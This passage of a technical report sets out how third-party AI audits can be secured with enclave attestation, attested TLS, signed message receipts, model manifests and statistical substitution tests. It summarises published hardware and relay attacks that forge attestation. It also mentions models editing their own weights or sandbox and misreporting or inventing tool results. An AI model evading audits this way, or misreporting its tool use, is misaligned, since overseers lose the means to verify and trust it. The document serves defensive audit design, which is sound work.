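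Later changes in memory are also easy to miss, because a launch measurement stays fixed once the enclave has started. Trask and colleagues suggest that if a model altered its own weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require additional software that keeps taking measurements during the test, such as the kernel module that Schambach and colleagues use to hash the AI application as it runs. Such measurements can catch a replaced program but might miss an intruder who changes only the program's data.

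Repeating the attestation during a long test is worthwhile because a new report would show if someone had restarted the enclave with different software. It would not reveal an intruder who broke into the approved software after launch.

### The physical attacks of 2025

All of these checks assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In late 2024, researchers broke AMD's protection with about $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM. AMD responded by adding a memory check at start-up, and the result appears in the PLATFORM_INFO field. Three more attacks followed in autumn 2025, each using a small device fitted to the server's memory.

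| Attack | Access and equipment cost | Products affected | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access; less than €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | They could read and alter protected memory |
| WireTap | Physical access; less than $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | They extracted the key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host's operating system; less than $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's confidential GPUs indirectly | They forged Intel reports and extracted secret keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

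Researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM. Their device behaves normally during start-up, so AMD's new memory check does not detect it. WireTap attacks SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes.

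The TEE.fail attack is the most relevant to AI audits because it works against current server chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", which let them sign false reports for any software. They could also present a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and they ran a language-model application that passed NVIDIA's checks with no enclave protection. An operator who did this during an audit could read the weights and the test questions while both sides saw a valid report.

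Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. A cloud operator already controls the host's kernel, so this requirement is an obstacle only for outsiders. The equipment fits within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 hobbyist on RAND's scale, but the necessary access is much harder to get. The people most likely to have it are the operator's own staff or someone who handles the server on its way to the data centre.

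The chip makers have not offered a fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

A software update would probably not be enough. All three attacks work because server chips encrypt the same data at the same address the same way each time, and Intel has indicated that new microcode can't change this. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, whereas the server version can protect 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel discontinued the earlier version partly for performance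 reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

The makers' position is consistent with their documents, which had long excluded physical attacks. But auditors can't exclude these attacks so easily if the company housing the machine is one of the parties the enclave is supposed to keep out.

### Forged reports without physical access

An attack from May 2026 requires no physical access. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which an AMD "Milan" processor derives its attestation keys. Milan is the third generation of AMD's EPYC server chips and the first to support SEV-SNP. An attacker with this secret can forge reports from that chip for any firmware version. To carry out the attack, they need full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a cloud operator has. Shen and Qin have published the code for the complete attack.

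The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. AMD can't repair the faulty code because it is permanently built into the chip. Instead, AMD relied on version numbers to let a verifier see when a machine was running old, vulnerable firmware. That defence fails once an attacker can forge the version number. In April, AMD told the researchers that the second stage of the attack needed no action because it depended on the first. It published a security notice about the first stage on 12 May.

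No field in a forged Milan report will look wrong, so the auditor should refuse Milan processors altogether. This is easy to enforce because AMD uses a separate intermediate certificate for each processor family. However, refusing them could limit the choice of host, since AWS's instructions list Milan as the only supported model on its dedicated hosts (servers reserved for a single customer).

Shen and Qin also list two other 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP, StackWarp and Fabricked. They report that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for flaws of this kind. The ordinary version check works well for these flaws if the auditor raises the minimum version it accepts to match the update.

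### Weighing the defences

Guarding the premises is the most direct defence against attacks that require physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. But if the provider houses the enclave, its guards will keep out strangers but not its own staff, who could have a motive to read the test questions. A host with no stake in the result is better. If the provider must be the host, the parties could require a representative of each side to be present whenever anyone opens the server.

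A remote auditor also needs evidence that the machine is in the guarded building, because an attestation report doesn't include the chip's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses this for confidential virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have begun checking where their machines are since TEE.fail. A stricter auditor could accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. *RFC 9334* allows this, because a verifier can trust the keys of individual devices instead of every device a manufacturer made.

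Checking a chip against the approved list depends on the CHIP_ID field. But AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with a key whose certificate doesn't identify the chip, and AWS uses this kind of key on servers that several customers share. Auditors should require reports signed with the individual chip's key. The delivery records in the hardware list also matter, because someone who stole that key while the chip was in transit could still forge reports after the server moved to a guarded building.

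Using two makers' hardware is a more mixed defence. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement across different types of enclave as protection against physical attacks. An auditor could also run the same test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the results. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each one, and the two chances are independent. The chance of breaking both, and so faking a matching pair of results, is

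0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

But the weights and questions are now on both machines, and breaking either one is enough to steal them. The chance of a leak rises from 5% to

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Adding a machine from a second maker therefore makes the result harder to fake but adds another place where secrets could leak. The benefit in practice is probably smaller than in this example, because TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, and both machines would probably use NVIDIA GPUs. The arrangement makes most sense when the model's weights are already public and the auditor can accept the test questions leaking. For secret weights, one well-guarded machine is better.

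Quick revocation limits the damage after someone discovers an attack. The chip maker can withdraw a compromised chip's certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject that chip's reports. The auditor should check the list just before each release of secrets, and treat a failure to reach the revocation service as a failed check. The auditor should also keep its own list of banned chips and processor families, since AMD's response to the Milan attack shows that a maker may decide not to act.

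Revocation can't help with an attack that nobody has noticed. The Intel machine in the TEE.fail experiment still had full trusted status when the researchers took its key. Revocation also can't recover weights or questions that have already leaked. An auditor can reduce how much might leak by sending the questions in batches, starting with the least sensitive, and repeating the checks before each batch. The provider can't send the weights in batches this way, because the model needs all of them to answer the first question.

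## Securing the messages between provider and auditor

Checking the enclave protects the test questions only if they then go to that enclave and nowhere else. An audit can secure the connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which most websites use, with some additions.

### What TLS provides and what it leaves out

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. In TLS 1.3, the auditor's computer picks a secret number x and the server picks a secret number y. The auditor sends gˣ and the server sends gʸ, where g is a public value. Both can compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ has no practical way to do so. Both computers derive their encryption keys from the shared secret, so nobody in between can read the questions or change them unnoticed.

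An impostor could also complete this exchange, so the server also signs a hash of the handshake messages with the private key that belongs to its certificate. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a certificate authority issues the certificate once the applicant has shown that it controls the domain name. The auditor therefore knows it has reached whoever controls that name.

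A valid certificate confirms a server's name but doesn't show what software the server runs. The server could be a secure enclave or an ordinary computer that saves every question. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem.

TLS also leaves little evidence for a regulator. The server signs only the handshake, and both sides hold the keys that protect the answers that follow, so either side could have forged them. An audit needs a signature on each message and a link between the connection and the enclave's attestation report.

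### Tying the connection to the enclave

An attested channel provides the link to the report:

1. At start-up, the enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. The auditor sends a nonce.
3. The enclave puts the nonce and the hash of its public key into the report that the chip signs.
4. The auditor checks the report, then hashes the public key that the server is using for this connection.
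5. If the two hashes match, the auditor sends the questions.

The Gemini pilot by Trask and colleagues relied on the same two values: a key pair created at start-up and a nonce from each participant.

A report containing only the nonce would not prevent a relay attack. Suppose an attacker has stolen the private key for the server's certificate. The auditor connects to the attacker's computer and sends its nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to the real enclave, receives a genuine report and passes it back. Every field is correct, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer, where the attacker can read the questions. Step 4 prevents this attack because the attacker's connection uses a different key from the one in the report.

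An honest company can create the same weakness by accident. Large services often use a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming connections across several servers, and many load balancers decrypt the traffic before forwarding it. The load balancer's operator can then read the questions, even if the load balancer sends them to a genuine enclave over another encrypted connection. Weinhold and colleagues warn that if the cloud provider's infrastructure handles the TLS key, the auditor must again trust the cloud provider.

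Step 4 detects a load balancer that uses its own key, but it misses a "split" arrangement, in which the private key stays in the enclave while the TLS software and the keys that encrypt the traffic are outside it. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) allow this arrangement but acknowledge that checking the key does not make the outside software secure. An audit should require the TLS software to run inside the enclave, where the measurement covers it. A load balancer can still direct the traffic without decrypting it.

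Another option is to encrypt the questions separately before they enter the TLS connection. In the protocol from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), the enclave publishes a public key with an attestation, and the provider and the auditor each encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. The second layer of encryption would add little time to an audit, since the model takes far longer to answer a question than a computer takes to encrypt one. The inner layer shouldn't replace TLS, because someone who recorded the encrypted files and later stole the enclave's private key could open them. TLS 1.3 creates a new shared secret for every session, so a key stolen later wouldn't expose old sessions.

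### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes Intel's early version of attested TLS, in which the server's certificate contains the information that ties the attestation report to the connection. This required only small changes to existing TLS software. But Sardar (2025) points out that a report made before the connection begins is not fresh for each session. Later designs therefore request the report during the handshake, but they have proved weaker than their designers expected.

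Some designs fail to verify the server's identity. In *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (May 2025), Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues reported that an IETF draft broke server authentication, based on a model in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for possible attacks. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura explain in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that the draft and Intel's protocol both sent attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the client learned which software it had reached but not whose machine was running it. An attacker could therefore divert the connection to any enclave, anywhere, that ran the same software. Breaking into just one such enclave would put every connection of this kind at risk.

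Auditors can prevent diversion by checking both the ordinary certificate and the report, and by accepting only chips on the agreed list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each chip's identifier. Checking this certificate took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

The other problem is a relay attack that works even if the report contains both the nonce and the key hash. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to the handshake and judged all of them insecure. To attack the usual combination of nonce and key hash, an attacker needs a copy of the enclave's private key. The attacker answers the auditor's connection on its own computer and forwards the nonce to the real enclave, which returns a report containing the right nonce and key hash. The attacker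 then completes the handshake with the copied key, so the check in step 4 passes.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record for the product Cocos AI, gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no complete workaround. The score is based on a difficult attack that requires local access to the machine, which a cloud operator has.

How worrying this is depends on how easily an enclave's key could leak. *TEE Anchor* assumes that only a physical attack could extract the key, so proof that the machine is in a well-guarded place would also protect against relays. But bugs in the enclave's own software could also leak it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds that a key can be guessable from the start if the machine's random numbers are poor. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently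 random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a key in an attested channel. An audit should assume that the key might leak, because protection against this kind of relay is available.

The protection is to put something into the report that only the two ends of the current connection can know. Weinhold and colleagues include the shared secret gˣʸ in the hash that the chip signs. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, wait until the handshake has finished and use a TLS function called an exporter, which derives a new value from the session's secrets:

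binding value = Hash(public key ‖ exported value),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. The exported value also depends on the verifier's nonce. In a relay, the attacker has one connection to the auditor and another to the enclave, each with its own secrets. The enclave signs a value from its own connection, the auditor computes a different one, and the check fails even if the attacker has the enclave's private key. This works only if the enclave's software refuses to request a report for a value that somebody else supplies.

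### The unfinished standard

The IETF's SEAT working group is writing a standard for attested TLS, including a version in which both sides attest to each other. The work is at an early stage. At the *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, only seven of the 26 people who answered had read the latest draft for attestation during the handshake.

Sheffer and colleagues still favoured that approach in August. They argue that it keeps all the security code in the TLS software, so applications don't have to change, and that each side knows the other's identity and condition as soon as the connection opens. In their draft, they try to prevent relays by hashing the opening handshake messages and the server's public key, but they acknowledge that the draft still needs formal validation. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that the hash contains no shared secret, so it cannot stop a relay. They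 also argue that a report made during the handshake cannot cover the key that will encrypt the questions, because the two sides derive that key only at the end.

The camps in this dispute overlap, since four people co-wrote both the August draft and the July draft on exported authenticators. Sardar campaigns for attestation after the handshake, but software makers have confirmed many of the findings. An older IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026, and Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. Later that month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the research but objects to headlines that declared confidential computing broken, because the flaw is in how certain protocols use attestation rather than in the hardware. Anjuna sells confidential-computing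 products, but the distinction is correct.

Attestation after the handshake is the better choice for an audit. The auditor needs to repeat the check during a long test anyway, and changing one specialised program is much easier than changing every application on the web. The program must send no questions until the check succeeds. It must also disable session resumption, which reopens an earlier TLS connection, because a resumed connection could carry data before the new check was complete.

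A good protocol can still fail if it is carelessly programmed. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report in which the field for the nonce and key hash was empty or missing. Before the audit, the auditor should therefore test that its own checking program rejects reports with an empty field, an old nonce or the wrong key.

### Showing the enclave who is calling

The enclave must also verify that it is connected to the auditor. Otherwise an impostor could test an unreleased model or use up the auditor's data allowance.

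Many online services identify callers by an API key, a secret string sent with each request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) notes that such credentials work for anyone who has them. An AI agent that holds one may also reveal it if an attacker manipulates the agent's instructions. With mutual TLS, the auditor has its own certificate and signs part of the handshake with its private key, which it never sends. The approved enclave software should contain the public keys of both the auditor and the provider, so that the measurement covers them and the host can't substitute a key of its own.

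The auditor's signature must also be tied to the current connection. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) examines FIDO UAF, a standard for logging in without a password. The standard made it optional to tie a login to its connection, and even that option identified only the endpoints, not the particular TLS session. The researchers attacked eBay's open-source FIDO UAF server and impersonated a legitimate user. An audit should require the link, which the auditor can create by signing a value exported from the TLS session.

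*PRA-TLS* (2026) lets an enclave check the program at the caller's end. To detect relays, two protected components on the caller's machine each derive a secret key from the hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it. Decryption fails if an attacker has obtained the evidence from a different machine. The protocol seems excessive for an auditor that receives only scores, but it would be more useful if the auditor received activations or other material that the provider wanted only approved software to handle.

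### Signed messages and receipts

An attested channel protects messages until they arrive, but afterwards either side could edit its copy. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with records of ordinary AI chats, which have appeared as evidence in US court cases. Anyone can forge a screenshot or edit exported text, and a link to a shared conversation may lead to a page the AI provider can change.

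For the record to last, the sender should sign each message before it enters the encrypted connection. Each message needs:

- the identities of the sender and recipient
- a sequence number
- the hash of the previous message
- the time
- the content
- the sender's signature over everything above.

The enclave should create a separate key pair for signing messages and include the public key in the hash in the attestation report. A regulator can then use the signature to trace an answer to the key, and the report to trace the key to the software that held it. Identifying the model still requires a separate proof.

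The recipient returns a signed receipt containing the message's number, hash and time of arrival. If the hash is a commitment, the provider can hold copies of the receipts without learning the questions. Xing and colleagues' system similarly links each question and answer in a chain, gathers the chains into a hash tree and has both the user and the server sign the root. The extra data added only 0.9% to the size of a 21 KB conversation.

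When a user asks for a new answer to the same question, the system starts a new branch and keeps the old one. An audit should likewise give every repeat a new number, since otherwise either side could keep the most convenient answer and discard the rest.

An agent's tool calls need receipts too, because a model may misreport what a tool returned. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call, which includes hashes of the input and output and the number of results. The auditor can then see if the model reports five results when the receipt lists three. The auditor can also detect calls the model made up, which have no receipt, and calls it left out, which have a receipt the model never mentions.

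### A five-message example

Suppose the auditor and the enclave exchange five messages. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| No. | Sender | Content | Hash of previous message | Hash of this message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor | Question A | 71c0, from this session's attestation report | 3f1a |
| 2 | Enclave | Answer A | 3f1a | b27c |
| 3 | Auditor | Question B | b27c | 90de |
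| 4 | Auditor | Question C | 90de | 4c55 |
| 5 | Enclave | Answers B and C | 4c55 | e108 |

The messages pass through a gateway that can change, drop or copy them but has neither side's private key.

The gateway alters message 2, so the auditor's check of the enclave's signature fails. The auditor asks for the message again and receives the original. The auditor then signs and sends message 3, which contains message 2's hash, b27c. Even someone who later stole the enclave's signing key could not replace answer A without breaking the link to message 3.

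Next, the gateway drops message 3. The enclave receives message 4 when it expects message 3, so the sequence number reveals the gap. The previous-message hash confirms it, because message 4 contains the hash 90de but the last message the enclave saw hashes to b27c. The enclave requests message 3, and the auditor resends the same signed message, because a rewritten version would leave two different messages with the same number, which would look like tampering.

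Finally, the gateway sends the enclave a copy of message 1. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a replay could give someone a second answer to choose from. The copy's signature is valid, but the enclave rejects the copy because it has already accepted a message numbered 1. If the gateway saved the copy and sent it at the start of the next session, the number would be correct again, but the enclave would still reject the copy because its previous-message hash comes from the old session's attestation report.

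Jin and colleagues combine timestamps with sequence numbers and nonces because a timestamp alone would miss a replay that arrives within a second or two.

### When no receipt arrives

None of these checks would detect the loss of message 5, because no later message would reveal the gap. The only sign would be that the enclave had not received a receipt.

If the enclave sends an answer and gets no receipt, it can't determine whether the connection broke, the host blocked the traffic, or the auditor disliked the answer and plans to deny having received it. Asking for a receipt for every receipt doesn't help, because the last one would always be unconfirmed.

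The parties can limit the damage, however. The enclave can withhold its next answer until it has a receipt for the previous one, so at most one answer is ever in dispute. If no receipt arrives by an agreed deadline, the sender can deposit the encrypted message with a neutral third party, which signs a dated record of the deposit and notifies the recipient. The contract can treat the deposit as delivery. It should also state that a receipt confirms only that the message arrived, not that the recipient agrees with its contents, which removes one reason to refuse a receipt. At the end of the exchange, both sides should sign a closing message that gives the total number of messages and the last hash.

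### Exchanges outside the enclave

Much of an audit takes place without an enclave. According to Charnock and colleagues, most outside evaluators still cannot access a developer's live internal systems, so they depend on the ordinary interface and on what the company tells them.

An answer from an ordinary API usually has no signature that a third party could check. A daily commitment to the transcript would stop the auditor from rewriting it later, but it wouldn't show that the answers came from the provider. It would be better for the provider's server to sign every answer along with the hash of the question. Some providers may hesitate, since a signed answer would also be strong evidence in a lawsuit.

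Documents are easier to secure. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss model worked partly from unpublished drafts of its risk assessment. In such cases, the provider can sign the hash and version number of each draft, and the reviewer can return a receipt. If the final assessment omits a warning, the reviewer can prove that an earlier version contained it.

Interviews depend most on trust. Both sides can sign the agreed notes, but employees may speak less freely if they have to put their names to criticism of their employer. For a confidential interview, the auditor could keep its own notes and publish only a cryptographic commitment to them. This would prove that the notes existed by the time the commitment was published, without revealing the employee's name.

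| Exchange | What the parties can sign | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary interface | Each question and answer, with its number and time | That the named model answered and that the provider did not keep the questions |
| Shared document | The hash, version and date, with a receipt | That the document is accurate and the provider has not held back a more important one |
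| Interview | Agreed notes or a recording | That the employee was candid and knew the facts |
| Demonstration of an internal system | The commands entered and the results on screen | That staff normally use the system in this form |

### Changing keys and dealing with theft

Schnabl and colleagues note that real systems need replay prevention and key rotation, but leave both out of their published protocols. An enclave gets new keys whenever it starts. If it restarts during a test, both sides should repeat the attestation and begin a new chain whose first message includes the last hash of the old one. Otherwise, someone could discard the messages from before the restart and present the rest as the whole test.

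The auditor and the provider use their own signing keys for longer. To replace one, the owner should announce the new public key in a message signed with both the old and new keys. The message should give the sequence number from which the new key applies. The owner then destroys the old private key, but everyone keeps the old public key and its certificate to check earlier messages.

Using a separate key for each purpose limits what a thief can do:

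| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Server's certificate key | Pose as the server | Recorded TLS 1.3 sessions stay unreadable, and a report tied to the session's secrets exposes the impostor |
| Enclave's signing key | Sign false answers | The auditor's signed messages fix the earlier answers; the parties shut down the enclave and start another with new keys |
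| Auditor's signing key | Approve code or sign receipts as the auditor | Immediate revocation, and a rule that two employees must approve any code |
| Provider's signing key | Approve code or sign documents as the provider | The same measures on the provider's side |

After a stolen key is revoked, the provider and auditor have to decide which of its old signatures still count. A thief can write any date on a false message, so the date inside a message doesn't prove when it was signed. A receipt from the other side or a timestamp from an independent service is much better evidence, because the thief can't forge either with the stolen key.

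A company could also falsely report that its key was stolen to disown an answer it regrets. Receipts and outside timestamps show that the answer existed before the report, but the company could claim that the theft happened earlier and went unnoticed. Cryptography can't settle that dispute, so the contract should make each party responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports the theft, unless it can prove that someone else made the signature.

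## Confirming which model was tested

A signature on an answer identifies the software that sent it, but that software can load any model. A secure channel protects answers regardless of which model produced them, so neither the signature nor the channel confirms which model was tested.

Services that resell access to well-known models, called "shadow APIs", often supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey in which about 45.8% of them failed a test of the model's identity, and one sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Resellers do this to save money, whereas a developer under audit would be more tempted to supply a more cautious version of the same model, which is harder to detect.

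Honest providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely next tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the bug, because the fault was in how the service ran the model.

### What the provider should commit to

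The provider should publish a commitment to the model before the first question, so that it can't pick a different one after seeing how the test is going. A hash of the weights is the obvious starting point, but it is too strict in one respect and too loose in another. Saving the same numbers in a new file format changes the hash and leaves the behaviour alone. Many other changes alter the behaviour and leave the hash alone:

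- A provider may store the weights at two bytes per number and convert them to one byte or less when it loads them. The hash of the stored file then describes numbers that never run.
- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies the main model. It could make the model refuse more often without touching the main file.
- The system prompt gives the model instructions that the user doesn't see.
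- Filters are separate programs that block questions or answers. Someone who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter.
- Sampling settings control how the service picks each token. A higher temperature, for example, makes unlikely tokens more frequent.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model, which a weight hash can represent, from that of a deployed agent, which also depends on its system prompt and tools. The paper adds that a model card, in which a developer describes a model, does not cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

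A manifest is a list that covers all of these parts. A full one would contain the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every file, in the precision that actually runs |
| Adapters | Hash of each one, or a statement that there are none |
| Text handling | Hash of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and of the template that wraps each message |
| Instructions and tools | Hash of the system prompt and of each tool's description and permissions |
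| Filters | Version, thresholds and whether each filter was on |
| Sampling | Temperature, limits on which tokens the service may choose, repetition penalties, maximum length and the method for generating random numbers |
| Routing | Any rule that sends some questions to another model |
| Software | Versions of the inference program and its libraries, including custom code |
| Hardware | GPU type, number of GPUs and how the model is split across them |
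| Batches | How many requests the GPU processed together at each step, recorded during the test |
| Use | Which public products run this exact configuration, and which rows differ for the others |

The last row matters because auditors often deliberately test a special version, such as METR's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The manifest should list how that version differs from the product, so that readers know which results also apply to the product.

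The provider can commit to each row separately and then publish one hash of all the commitments. It can later show a referee the system prompt, for example, without revealing anything about the weights. Each commitment needs its own random number because values such as the temperature are easy to guess. In an enclave, the launch measurement usually doesn't cover the weights, so the approved loading program should hash the weight files as it reads them and include the hash in a signed message.

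The provider could still commit to a false manifest, and the methods for detecting this depend on how much access the auditor has.

### Statistical tests on the answers

An auditor with only an ordinary interface can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin made this into a formal two-sample test in 2024, called Model Equality Testing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain the version they used. The auditor sends the same prompts to both models, collects two piles of answers and counts how many positions in a pair of answers hold the same token. The test statistic is

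agreement within pile 1 + agreement within pile 2 − 2 × agreement between the piles,

where each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose that two answers from the same pile agree in 12 of 50 positions on average, but two from different piles agree in only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two new piles and recalculates, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles reach 6, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

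The test performed poorly against careful cheating. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers with those of a compressed version, the test flagged the substitution about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly flags an honest provider. Other text-based methods were no better at detecting compression. Trained classifiers scored close to 50%, the same as guessing, and benchmark scores barely changed (82.17% against 81.99% for Qwen2-72B on the MMLU knowledge test). When asked which model it was, the model usually gave the right family name, but a system prompt could change that answer.

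Honest providers are also a problem for this kind of test, because they choose different temperatures, penalties and system prompts and rarely document them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that such choices shift all the answers together, whereas a part-time substitute produces a few answers that stand out. They give each answer a score for how surprising the claimed model would find it:

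z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprise at that point under the model, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. The test finds the single temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds what honest configurations produce.

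On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in interface charges. Detection depended heavily on the substitute, as the results for services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B show:

| Substitute | Detection rate, 10% of short answers replaced | Detection rate, 10% of long answers replaced | Detection rate, 5% of long answers replaced |
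|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another company's model) | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sibling with another design) | 73% | 100% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), outside host | 33% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), developer's own platform | 42% | 0% | 0% |

Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400. The last two rows involve the same older model, so the gap between 69% and 0% presumably comes from how the two companies run it. Even when the older model on the developer's platform supplied a quarter of the long answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time with 400 requests. The test also passed services that compressed the weights to four bits per number, at least on short answers. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged a service that added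 its own system prompt, although the weights may have been correct.

With a budget of 200 answers, the test can't detect very rare substitution. If 1% of the answers come from another model, that is only two, and even the most sensitive configuration requires at least six to trigger the alarm.

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings instead. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. A classifier learns these habits from known models and marks the answers that look wrong for the claimed one. The share of marked answers then gives an estimate of how much traffic the substitute handles:

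share replaced = (f − a) / (q − a),

where f is the rate of marked answers in the audit, a the rate for the true model and q the rate for the substitute. If the true model triggers a mark 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the audited service 20%, the estimate is 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%. On pairs of commercial models that differed enough to be usable, IRIS caught 30% replacement 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

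It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model, and attributed this to real differences in compression and low-level software. An auditor would have to decide whether such differences count as substitution, and a manifest makes that easier. A cheating provider could also easily recognise requests for random digits and send them to the real model.

An auditor of an unreleased model usually has neither the weights, which *API-TAIL* needs, nor a trusted service already running the right model, which IRIS needs. The results for these tests cover only cheaper models, not a more cautious version of the same model. Statistical tests are most useful after the audit, when the auditor can compare answers with a set from the confirmed model.

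### Recomputing the answers

Someone with the model's weights can run the same prompt again and check whether the answer matches, but answers often differ even when the model is the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the second 0.4 in the same way, so the total is 100. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and every later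 token may then differ.

The checker avoids this chain reaction by feeding the finished answer back into the model, which then predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the provider's answer. This takes a single pass and is often three to five times faster per token than generating the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also deal with random sampling. Services generate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a checker with the seed can repeat the draw. In the common method they studied, each possible token gets a total score:

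total = model's score + temperature × random noise.

The service picks the token with the highest total. The checker calculates the same totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest one. If the provider's token has a total of 8.30 and the checker's highest is 8.31, rounding is a good explanation, but if the provider's token has 5.10, something else is wrong.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished honest runs from runs with four-bit compression almost perfectly. Subtler changes needed more text, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a compressed cache (the model's working memory of the conversation). The method sometimes missed the smallest changes. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from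 a mixture of GPU types.

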